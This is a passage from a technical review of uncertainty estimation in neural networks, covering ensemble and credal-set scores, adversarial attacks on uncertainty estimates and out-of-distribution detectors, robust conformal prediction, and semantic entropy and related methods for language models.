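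The entropy formula can also produce correlation. With two classes, each member's probabilities depend on the gap between its two class scores. Suppose this gap differs by 1 between two members.

| Average gap | Members' probabilities for "cat" | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.96 bits | 0.044 bits |
| 4.6 | 0.994 and 0.984 | 0.087 bits | 0.0018 bits |

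The members disagree equally about the gap in both rows, but the mutual information is about 25 times smaller when they are confident. For small disagreements, it is approximately

½ · s² · p(1 − p)

in natural units, where s² is the variance of the gap and p is the average probability. The factor p(1 − p) rises and falls with the entropy, so the two scores rank inputs identically unless the members' disagreement about the gap varies enough between inputs.

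Combining two different methods separated the scores better. Mahalanobis distance was almost uncorrelated with human disagreement, and its rank correlation with the plain network's uncertainty was only 0.15. DDU pairs two scores in much the same way, but Mahalanobis distance had an advantage because it was tuned on the corruptions in this test.

Mucsányi and colleagues compared how well 12 methods detected corruption. A network with several output heads did best when they used the most effective summary of its predictions, but it did no better than the plain network when they summarized them with mutual information.

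These networks were trained on a large dataset, where epistemic uncertainty may be small. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro followed up in 2024 with networks trained on reduced datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues accept that small training sets are a different case worth studying, but when they added more epistemic uncertainty to their data, the correlations did not fall much.

### Sets of probabilities instead of averages

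An ensemble's predictions can also define a probability range for each class. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three conflicting weather forecasts, which put the chance of rain at 20%, 10% and 70%, of sun at 60%, 20% and 10%, and of cloud at 20%, 70% and 20%. The averages are about 33% for rain, 30% for sun and 37% for cloud, which hides the conflict. The ranges are 10–70% for rain, 10–60% for sun and 20–70% for cloud. All the distributions within these ranges form a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions.

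Their epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. With ensembles of five ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN digits with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.896 for mutual information. The ordinary entropy of the averaged prediction scored higher than both, at 0.948. On ImageNet-O, a set of images that are hard to detect as unfamiliar, ordinary entropy was at chance (0.502), while mutual information scored 0.657 and the entropy difference 0.662.

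In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared sets with ordinary collections of predictions more systematically. They computed both representations from the same networks, so differences in accuracy could not affect the result. They tested six types of model, including dropout, deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble, with ten runs each on 14 benchmarks, and used three measures for each representation.

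The table shows averages over the six model types. The error-rejection column gives accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, and the other two columns give AUROC.

| Measure | Representation | Error rejection, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Detection, ships from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | distribution | 0.9807 | 0.766 | 0.869 |
| Label-wise variance | distribution | 0.9815 | 0.769 | 0.866 |
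| Wasserstein distance | distribution | 0.9823 | 0.817 | 0.882 |
| Entropy difference | set | 0.9764 | 0.780 | 0.852 |
| Generalized Hartley measure | set | 0.9822 | 0.830 | 0.886 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | set | 0.9819 | 0.804 | 0.877 |

The Hartley measure, which is set-based, had the highest average AUROC on all four OOD detection tests in the main experiments. Wasserstein distance, which is distribution-based, won the most significance tests for error rejection, but its lead over the Hartley measure was never more than 0.0003. The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of representation. On SVHN, the best and worst measures within each representation differed by about 0.05, while the best set measure and the best distribution measure differed by 0.013.

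With two classes, the Hartley measure is the width of the probability range, and Wasserstein distance is the members' total distance from their median. A range of 0–1 gets a Hartley score of 1 whether the members are spread evenly or split between the extremes. This avoids mutual information's tendency to score polarized ensembles higher, but a single unusual member can determine the width. Four members at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give the same range as three at 0.9 and two at 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

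The entropy difference has a more serious flaw, because it is 1 bit for both the probability range 0.5–1 and the range 0–1. In the 2026 study, it did better than mutual information on both CIFAR-10 detection tests, consistent with the 2024 results, but worse on the ship tests and on error rejection. The Hartley measure is harder to compute because it sums over every subset of the classes. There are 1,024 subsets for ten classes and more than 10³⁰⁰ for ImageNet's 1,000.

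A single network can also produce a credal set. Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024), in *CreINNs*, give each weight a range, as in the interval networks of Oala and colleagues, and convert the outputs into a probability range for each class. The loss used for regression doesn't work here because classification labels are exactly 0 or 1, and requiring the ranges to contain them can shrink the ranges to single points. Training instead uses one distribution chosen from the set. *CreINNs* reports uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of variational networks and deep ensembles.

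### The July 2026 ratings

Gillis and Trappenberg rate methods on OOD detection and calibration, based on published experiments. "High" means comparable to a deep ensemble, "medium" means clearly better than softmax confidence but worse than an ensemble, and "low" means close to softmax confidence or worse.

| Method | OOD detection | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | high | high |
| DUQ, DDU and DUE | high | medium to high |
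| SNGP | medium to high | medium to high |
| Evidential, prior and posterior networks | medium to high | medium |
| Dropout, variational networks and SWAG | medium | medium |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | low | medium |
| BatchEnsemble | low | low |
| Conformal prediction | not rated | guarantees average coverage |
| Temperature scaling | not rated | helps on familiar data only |

The ratings are not directly comparable because the underlying studies used different architectures, datasets and distribution shifts. Some ratings in the full table are inferences from a method's design, because direct tests were missing.

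Because "high" means comparable to an ensemble, no method can score above an ensemble on this scale, which is a further limitation. Credal deep ensembles, which train their members to output probability ranges, score slightly above "medium" for detection, even though the paper that introduced them reported better detection than ordinary ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg note that independent tests of that method are still limited.

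The ratings also have no column for error rejection, and this omission matters most for methods like DDU. DDU's "high" rating is based mainly on the paper that introduced it and refers to detecting images from other datasets. Its density score came last in Mucsányi and colleagues' corruption test and was worse than softmax entropy at ranking errors in all four tests by Postels and colleagues.

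## Inputs altered by an attacker

An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage to a particular network on a particular input, whereas the changes caused by snow and sensor noise do not depend on the network. If a score depends linearly on d pixel values, a random change typically shifts it by only about 1/√d as much as the worst change of the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the worst change shifts the score about 55 times as much as a typical random one. Good results on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

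An attacker may have one of three aims:

- **Making a wrong answer look certain** gets it past the cutoff in selective prediction.
- **Making a right answer look doubtful** causes needless abstention or floods human reviewers with false alarms.
- **Making an unfamiliar input look familiar** gets it past an OOD detector.

Most tests limit the change to a small radius, usually measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that a change too small to alter an image's meaning should change neither the answer nor its uncertainty. A weaker hope is that the uncertainty will rise and expose the attack.

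### Dirichlet networks

Kopetzki and colleagues tested both hopes on a posterior network, a prior network, a standard evidential network and a network distilled from an ensemble. They altered CIFAR-10 images to change the predicted class, then used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well uncertainty separated the altered images from the originals. With equal numbers of each, chance is 50% and the lowest possible score is 31%. The networks scored 48–63% at an attack radius of 0.1 and 33–49% at a radius of 1. At a radius of 4, the posterior and distilled networks scored 31%, which means that nearly every altered image had lower uncertainty than nearly every original.

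The networks also became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with scores falling from 93–99% to 1–25% at a radius of 1. That drop probably exaggerates the damage to the uncertainty estimates. Judging by the figures, right answers seem to have been the positive cases, so a random ranking would score the same as the network's accuracy, which the attack also lowers.

Other attacks targeted the uncertainty estimates directly. The table shows how well the networks separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN digits under attacks of radius 0.5, which change a typical pixel value by about 2 out of 255 brightness levels.

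| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 images altered to look unfamiliar | SVHN digits altered to look familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 81.8% | 22.4% | 23.3% |
| Prior | 54.4% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| Distilled | 82.8% | 28.9% | 20.8% |
| Evidential | 80.3% | 21.7% | 34.6% |

If the test used the standard 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 26,032 SVHN test images, a random ranking would score 28% and the worst possible ranking 15.4%. The prior and distilled networks scored exactly 15.4% in both directions at a radius of 4, so the ranking was completely reversed.

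*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) finds the first problem in CLIP, a much larger kind of model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. On most of 16 datasets, an attacker's changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value lowered both accuracy and entropy, so the wrong answers looked more certain. The paper defends against this with a training method that controls both the total amount of evidence and the balance between classes. This made the ordering of clean and altered inputs by uncertainty more consistent.

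### Ensembles and dropout

An attacker can ruin a network's uncertainty estimates without causing any extra errors. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered ImageNet photographs so that the network became less confident in its correct predictions and more confident in its wrong ones. The predicted classes stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

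The table gives the error rate among answered cases, averaged over every possible share of cases answered. Answering in random order would give the overall error rate. The attacker could see the target's predicted labels but not its internal workings, and changed each pixel value by at most 0.005.

| Method | Before | After | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 43.7% | 24% |
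| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 27.9% | 22% |
| Single MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 28% |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, 30 passes | 9.5% | 21.3% | 28% |

The ensemble did better than the single network, but its ranking was still worse than random. Dropout helped slightly. The ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 rows are not directly comparable, because the attacker had other ResNet-50s to work from. When the attacker did not have them, the ensemble's figure rose only to 18.2%.

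When the attacker had full access to the target model, the ensembles lost most of their advantage. The average error rose about eightfold for both the single ResNet-50 and the ensembles, although larger ensembles still did better than smaller ones. Nearly all of EfficientNet's 20% most confident answers were wrong. Standard adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, gave little protection. One practical obstacle for the attacker is that they must know, or guess well, which answers are right.

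Networks that learn a distribution over weights are also vulnerable. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tests a variational network trained on handwritten digits. Small changes to the inputs shifted its predictive entropy substantially and made it much worse at detecting images from notMNIST, a dataset of letters.

### Distance scores

Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector against images designed to have a small distance, and concluded that it was robust. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) later contradicted this. A small change to a familiar image raised its score from a typical value of about 1,000 to about 2,800, well inside the unfamiliar range. The features came from a large vision transformer, so strong features alone did not prevent the attack. The most effective defences were combining several detectors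 and using relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole.

An attack on the classifier can also get past a detector that the attacker did not target. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors on images altered only to change the predicted class. They found none adequate and rated only the two Mahalanobis-type scores as even partly robust.

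In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied large, visible changes that turn an image into coloured noise without changing the network's original answer or its near-total confidence. On CIFAR-10, a separately trained network recognized only 49% of the altered images, and a pilot with five people also found a large gap between human and model. Borji set each detector's cutoff to flag 5% of ordinary images. Softmax confidence and the energy score flagged none of the altered images, while Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. Calibration error was close to zero because the answers still matched the original labels.

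But an attacker who took the Mahalanobis detector into account evaded it without making the attack less successful. Adversarial training did not help, even though it made the network more resistant to ordinary small changes. A high detection rate against attacks that ignore the detector is therefore poor evidence that it will catch attacks that target it.

*HALO* (2025) uses a toy problem with two features to argue that training a classifier to resist attacks is not enough for robust detection. The training must also include altered versions of both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

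### Restoring conformal coverage

An attacker changes the new input to raise its error but leaves the calibration cases alone. The new error then tends to rank near the top of the calibration errors instead of being equally likely to take any rank, so the new input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases and coverage can fall far below its target. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes another attack, which preserves coverage but enlarges the prediction sets until they are useless.

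Robust conformal prediction restores the coverage bound for changes up to a chosen radius r. For each label, it finds a lower bound on the error score over all inputs within r of the received input, and includes the label if this bound is at or below the usual threshold. Because the original input lies within r of the altered one, every label in the ordinary set for the original input is also in the robust set for the altered input. If the ordinary sets have 90% coverage on unaltered inputs, the robust sets have at least 90% coverage under attack. The robust sets are larger because they must account for every possible change within r.

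A tight lower bound is hard to find. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) train networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate L. If the score also changes by at most L_s per unit of output, they subtract L·L_s·r from it to get the bound. On ImageNet, with a 90% target and a radius r of 0.02, their method took 0.012 seconds per image and returned sets containing 111 of the 1,000 labels on average. An earlier method that ran the network 1,024 times per image took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels.

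That earlier method uses randomized smoothing, which works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the results. The noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap, which limits how much the average can differ between them. Gendler and colleagues introduced randomized smoothing to conformal prediction in 2021. They raised the threshold by a margin that depends on the radius and the strength of the noise, as *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), later work found their formal guarantee invalid, and the corrected method often returns every label. The method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) calculates the bound only once in total but still needs many forward passes per image.

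Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced this to one pass by bounding coverage instead of individual scores:

1. Add noise of standard deviation σ once to each calibration input and once to the new input. This treats all the cases alike, so it preserves exchangeability.
2. For a given unaltered input, let β be the probability, over the new noise, that the set contains the true label. After any change of length up to r, this probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution.
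3. This function is convex, so its average over inputs is at least its value at the average coverage.
4. To guarantee 90% under attack, calibrate for coverage of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ).

The table applies the formula with σ = 0.5 and gives the reported set sizes for a ResNet on ImageNet.

| Radius | Coverage to calibrate for | Average number of labels | Sets with at most 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 14 | 43% |
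| 0.25 | 96.3% | 34 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 98 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 275 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 99.95% | 1,000 | 0% |

With a larger vision transformer, processing 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 71 minutes with 128 passes per image. Earlier smoothing methods need roughly 64 to 128 passes to produce sets of similar size.

These radii are small compared with the attacks above. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the single ResNet-50, they changed each pixel value by about 0.0034 on average. At the usual image size of 224 × 224, that change has a Euclidean length of about 1.3, which is larger than the radius at which the sets contain every label.

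The number of calibration cases is another constraint. On CIFAR-10, the average set grew from 5.3 labels at a radius of 0.5 to all ten at 0.75. At the larger radius, the formula requires 99.73% coverage, which takes at least 369 calibration cases, but the experiment had only about 205.

The guarantee also averages over the noise, so it fails if the attacker knows the noise in advance. The same image can get noticeably different sets on different runs. The guarantee covers only whether the set contains the true label, so an attacker can still make the sets larger.

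Calibrating on attacked examples is a less conservative defence, but it does not give the same worst-case protection. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that coverage changes predictably with the strength of the attack used in calibration, and that a suitable strength keeps coverage near its target over a range of later attacks. They also report that adversarial training makes the prediction sets smaller, whereas *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites work in which it made them larger even on unaltered data. Both can be true if the training removes more labels from the sets for attacked inputs than it adds to the sets for ordinary inputs.

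### Guarantees for the other families

Some distributional and similarity-based methods have similar guarantees, but these bound the confidence, the calibration error or the decision, not the coverage of the true answer.

For predicted probabilities, *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses two certificates for each input, which guarantee that within the radius the predicted class cannot change and its confidence stays between two known limits. It combines them to bound how much an attacker can worsen calibration. *CalCErt* (2026) extends this to medical images and bounds the calibration error in each confidence bin, without retraining the network. Its bounds were informative across 220 combinations of task, type of change and network.

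Kopetzki and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify whether a Dirichlet network's decision about whether an input was familiar could change. With noise of 0.1 and ordinary training, the posterior network's decision was correct and certified for 99% of SVHN digits but only 24% of CIFAR-10 images. For another 75% of the CIFAR-10 images, the certificate guaranteed that the wrong decision would not change. The prior network's decision was correct and certified for 83% of CIFAR-10 images but only 4% of SVHN digits. Training on altered examples did not make any network equally robust on both datasets.

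Other certificates cover out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that an attacker alters to raise the network's confidence. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) give upper limits on the confidence an attacker can produce near a particular OOD input. The closest equivalent for similarity-based methods is *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019), which builds density models of in-distribution and OOD data into the classifier. The classifier is guaranteed to have low confidence far from the training data, but this guarantee does not cover a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor score added to an existing network.

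None of these works certifies the disagreement between ensemble members or dropout passes. Randomized smoothing could in principle do so because it works with any function, but it would require a lot of computation. An ordinary smoothing certificate takes about 2,000 forward passes per input, and an ensemble of five would need about 10,000.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses less computation in exchange for a weaker guarantee. It replaces the certificate that a prediction will not change with a one-pass test calibrated on held-out data. On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, the full certificate approved 70% of images using 2,000 passes each. The new test approved 56% using 51 passes each, 50 to choose the predicted label and one for the test itself. The test guarantees only that, on average, an attacker can change the prediction and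 still get approval for at most 5% of future inputs.

Applying robust conformal prediction to an ensemble or a distance score gives prediction sets with guaranteed coverage for perturbations within the radius, but an attacker can still manipulate the underlying uncertainty estimate.

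## The four families applied to language models

Leading language models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, which currently has 3,000 open-answer questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm reports the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

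The rate depends on how often a model declines to answer, as well as on how well it distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A model that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate means that about 5% of all its responses were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a combined score of 48. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the figures for both Gemini models, Opus was right on about 65% of questions and wrong on 17%, giving more correct answers than Carbon but almost four times as many wrong ones.

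A model's willingness to decline questions can also change without much change in what it knows. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A separate uncertainty score for each answer would let users set their own cutoff instead of relying on the model's.

### Why text changes the problem

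An image classifier with ten classes outputs ten probabilities. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product

P(s | x) = Π_i P(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1}, x).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, so no program can list them all. Many of them also mean the same thing. "Paris" and "It was Paris" are different sequences, so a model can split its probability between them even when all its likely answers name the same city.

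Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, describe further difficulties. A method has to combine the uncertainties of many tokens into one number, and users often want a score for each claim rather than one for the whole text. The tokens also depend on each other, so one false claim early in an answer can lead to more.

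Training a deep ensemble of large language models takes too much computation to be practical. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model takes less, but ensembles made this way did poorly in Seligmann and colleagues' text classification tests.

### Token probabilities

Distributional methods for text compute uncertainty mainly from token probabilities. The simplest score is 1 − P(s | x), where s is the answer and x is the input, and it requires almost no extra computation. But it tends to rate longer answers as more uncertain. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer 0.12, even if both express the same fact with the same certainty.

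Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens removes this penalty but can hide doubt about a key token. Suppose an eight-token answer gives the year of a battle. Seven tokens have probabilities of 0.99, and the year has a probability of 0.2. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.19, but the geometric mean per token is 0.81, which suggests confidence. Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods that Vashurin and colleagues implement, replaces individual tokens with the model's alternatives and checks whether the claim's meaning changes, so it would count a different year as doubt but not a different word for "battle".

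Another approach is to have the model check its own answer. In P(True), the model is given a question with a proposed answer, and the score is the probability it assigns to the option "True". This score is still distributional, but the distribution is over whether the answer is correct. Users can also prompt the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. That stated confidence is generated text, so it fits none of the four families, and nothing in the procedure makes it match the token probabilities.

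### Semantic entropy

Sampling now usually means drawing several answers from one model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the spread of their meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed used to pick each token.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model judges this by comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group.
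3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x).

If the provider hides the token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace them. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed similarly. The table shows it applied to the question "Which city hosted the 1900 Summer Olympics?"

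| Ten sampled answers | Entropy of the exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 "Paris", 3 "It was Paris", 2 "In Paris", 1 "Paris, France" | 1.85 bits | 0 |
| 4 "Paris", 3 "It was Paris", 2 "London", 1 "Paris, France" | 1.85 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 5 "Paris", 5 "London" | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The entropy of the wordings does not distinguish the top two cases, and it is lowest when the model's answers are most evenly split between cities.

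Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful, although the year alone was probably enough.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy. If all ten share one meaning, the estimate is zero, but the 95% lower confidence bound on that meaning's probability is only 74%. The spread of the answers also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. Two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.1, and the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.12 bits. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of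 sampling.

### One model's spread is not disagreement between models

Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, samples from one language model all come from the same weights, so drawing more of them only improves the estimate of that model's single predicted distribution. In the entropy decomposition used for ensembles, semantic entropy is the entropy of one member, and the mutual information is zero. Semantic entropy therefore measures the same kind of quantity as a distributional method, although estimating it requires sampling.

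The difference matters for questions with several right answers. Asked to name a city in Portugal, a model might answer Lisbon, Porto or Braga, which gives a high semantic entropy even without a lack of knowledge. This resembles input C, where more data would not settle the answer. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They attribute the errors their method detects to a lack of knowledge, which is reasonable for their tests because trivia questions and arithmetic problems usually have one right answer.

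### How well it predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and school mathematics. The table shows AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

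| Score | AUROC | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning |
| P(True) | 0.698 | sampled answers, a self-check and up to 20 labelled examples |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 | sampled answers and their token probabilities |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 | the model's final hidden state and labelled examples |

Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict whether a language model's answer is right. The classifier uses the model's hidden states, which are the internal representations the model computes as it processes and generates text. It performed worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy has no such training step, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

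The test conditions suited semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Models answering from memory probably guess more, and the method detects inconsistent guesses. P(True) also seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for today's much more capable models.

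Longer texts need an extra step. Vashurin and colleagues write that sampling cannot score individual claims, because a second version of a text may not mention the same facts. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the text into claims and having a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They sample three new answers to each question and compute the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this entropy predicted false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether a claim was true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the method had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

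### When every sample agrees on a false answer

Suppose a model has learned from its training text that people use only 10% of their brains. If we ask it about this ten times, it gives the same false answer each time. The semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. More samples would not reveal the error, and the token probabilities may also be high.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The term excludes errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that training has rewarded. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad confidently and systematically.

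The overall AUROC of 0.79 limits how common such errors could have been in the tests. If consistent errors have the same semantic entropies as right answers, the method ranks them at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. At most 42% of the errors could then be consistent ones, and only if the method ranked every other error perfectly.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations are a main category of error, because embedding regression can in principle detect other kinds too and still did worse than semantic entropy. This argument is fairly weak because the regression had only 400 training examples per dataset and may have missed patterns that a larger training set would reveal.

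### Two meanings of similarity

For language models, "similarity" can refer to closeness between sampled answers or to closeness between an input and the training data.

**Similarity between answers** still requires sampling. Vashurin and colleagues implement methods of this kind, which draw K answers, fill a K × K matrix S with the similarity of every pair, and summarize the matrix. The simplest summary counts the groups of equivalent answers, and another averages the dissimilarity over all entries of the matrix. With similarities of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, ten answers give these values.

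| Group sizes | Number of groups | Average dissimilarity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.72 bits |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

The count of meanings doesn't distinguish an 8–2 split from an even one. Its advantage is a version for partial similarity, which rescales the matrix and adds up its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the result is 2/(1 + s), which equals 1 for identical meanings, 2 for unrelated ones and 1.33 for a similarity of 0.5. The BSkyB answers, a year and a date in that year, would therefore count as between one and two meanings.

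**Hidden-state density** methods apply Mahalanobis distance or a similar density score to the model's hidden states. They don't require sampling, but the user needs access to training data to compute the score. For a model trained on a large part of the public internet, that data may be unavailable or too large to process. The user can substitute a smaller reference set, but the score then measures familiarity only relative to that set.

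A model may not know the answer to a familiar question. For example, a question about an obscure poet's birth year closely resembles thousands of questions about famous poets, so its hidden state may lie in a dense region even if the training text never gave the year. Hybrid uncertainty quantification, another method in the benchmark, combines density with token probabilities by ranking inputs on both.

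### Conformal sets and filtered claims

Conformal prediction can turn any of these scores into a set of answers. Suppose a user has 99 calibration questions with known answers and wants 90% coverage. For each question, the user samples answers, groups them by meaning, and computes a score equal to one minus the share of samples in the correct group. If no sample was correct, the score is infinite. The 90th smallest score is the threshold, and the set for a new question contains every meaning whose score is at or below it.

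If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90%. This coverage is marginal, meaning it is averaged over all questions, so it could be much lower for medical questions than for trivia. The guarantee also depends on the procedure that decides whether two answers match. If this procedure accepts wrong answers during calibration, the guarantee is only that the set contains an answer the procedure would accept, which may be wrong.

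A language model's possible answers cannot all be listed, as a classifier's can, so the right answer may be missing from the samples. If it appeared among the samples for only 80 of the 99 questions, the 90th smallest score is infinite, and the set would have to include every possible answer. The highest coverage these samples can guarantee with a finite threshold is 80%. Drawing more samples might raise this limit, but it would not help on questions where the model always gives the same false answer.

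For longer texts, a conformal procedure can remove doubtful claims instead:

1. Split each calibration answer into claims, label each claim true or false, and give each a confidence score.
2. For each answer, record the highest confidence among its false claims, or minus infinity if it has none.
3. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, take the 90th smallest of these values as the threshold.
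4. In a new answer, keep only the claims whose confidence is above the threshold.

Under exchangeability, the remaining text has at least a 90% probability of containing no false claims. This is stricter than requiring 90% of the claims to be true. But it doesn't guarantee that the text is complete or useful, because an empty text contains no false claims. For example, suppose an answer has true claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 and false claims with confidences of 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.8 removes both false claims, but also the true claim at 0.7.

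This guarantee still holds when the model makes consistent errors, but the filter has to remove more claims. If more than 10% of the calibration answers contain a false claim with the maximum confidence, the threshold reaches that maximum and the filter removes everything. Calibration accounts for how often the model is confidently wrong, but it doesn't identify which confident claims are false.

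Both guarantees can fail in a conversation, where later questions depend on earlier answers and the cases are therefore not exchangeable.

### Cost and broader comparisons

LM-Polygraph, a benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, puts many of these methods in one framework. Its eleven tasks cover question answering, translation, summarization and fact-checking claims in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The table summarizes the resources the main types of score need.

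| Score | Computation | Training data needed | Works from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | low, medium for some | no | no |
| Spread of sampled answers | high | no | some versions |
| Hidden-state density | low | yes | no |
| P(True) | medium | no | one version |
| Stated confidence | low to medium | no | yes |

These ratings are relative. For example, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) rates most sampling methods as medium. Semantic entropy needs ten sampled answers in addition to the one the user sees. Grouping these ten takes from 9 comparisons if they all agree to 45 if they all differ, and each comparison may require two checks.

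Drawing extra samples may be affordable for short factual answers, but often isn't for long tasks. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of Gemini 4 Carbon at $7.76 per task in its Intelligence Index, which includes coding and scientific research. At that price, ten extra samples would add about $78 per task.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, which takes less computation than sampling several answers. Because the classifier learns to reproduce semantic entropy, its training doesn't teach it to detect errors on which all the samples would agree.

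Vashurin and colleagues report that scores based on token probabilities often perform about as well as methods that need more computation. This seems to conflict with the large advantage of semantic entropy in Farquhar and colleagues' table. Answer length may partly explain the difference. A full sentence can be worded in many more ways than a one-word answer, so grouping answers by meaning removes more irrelevant variation.

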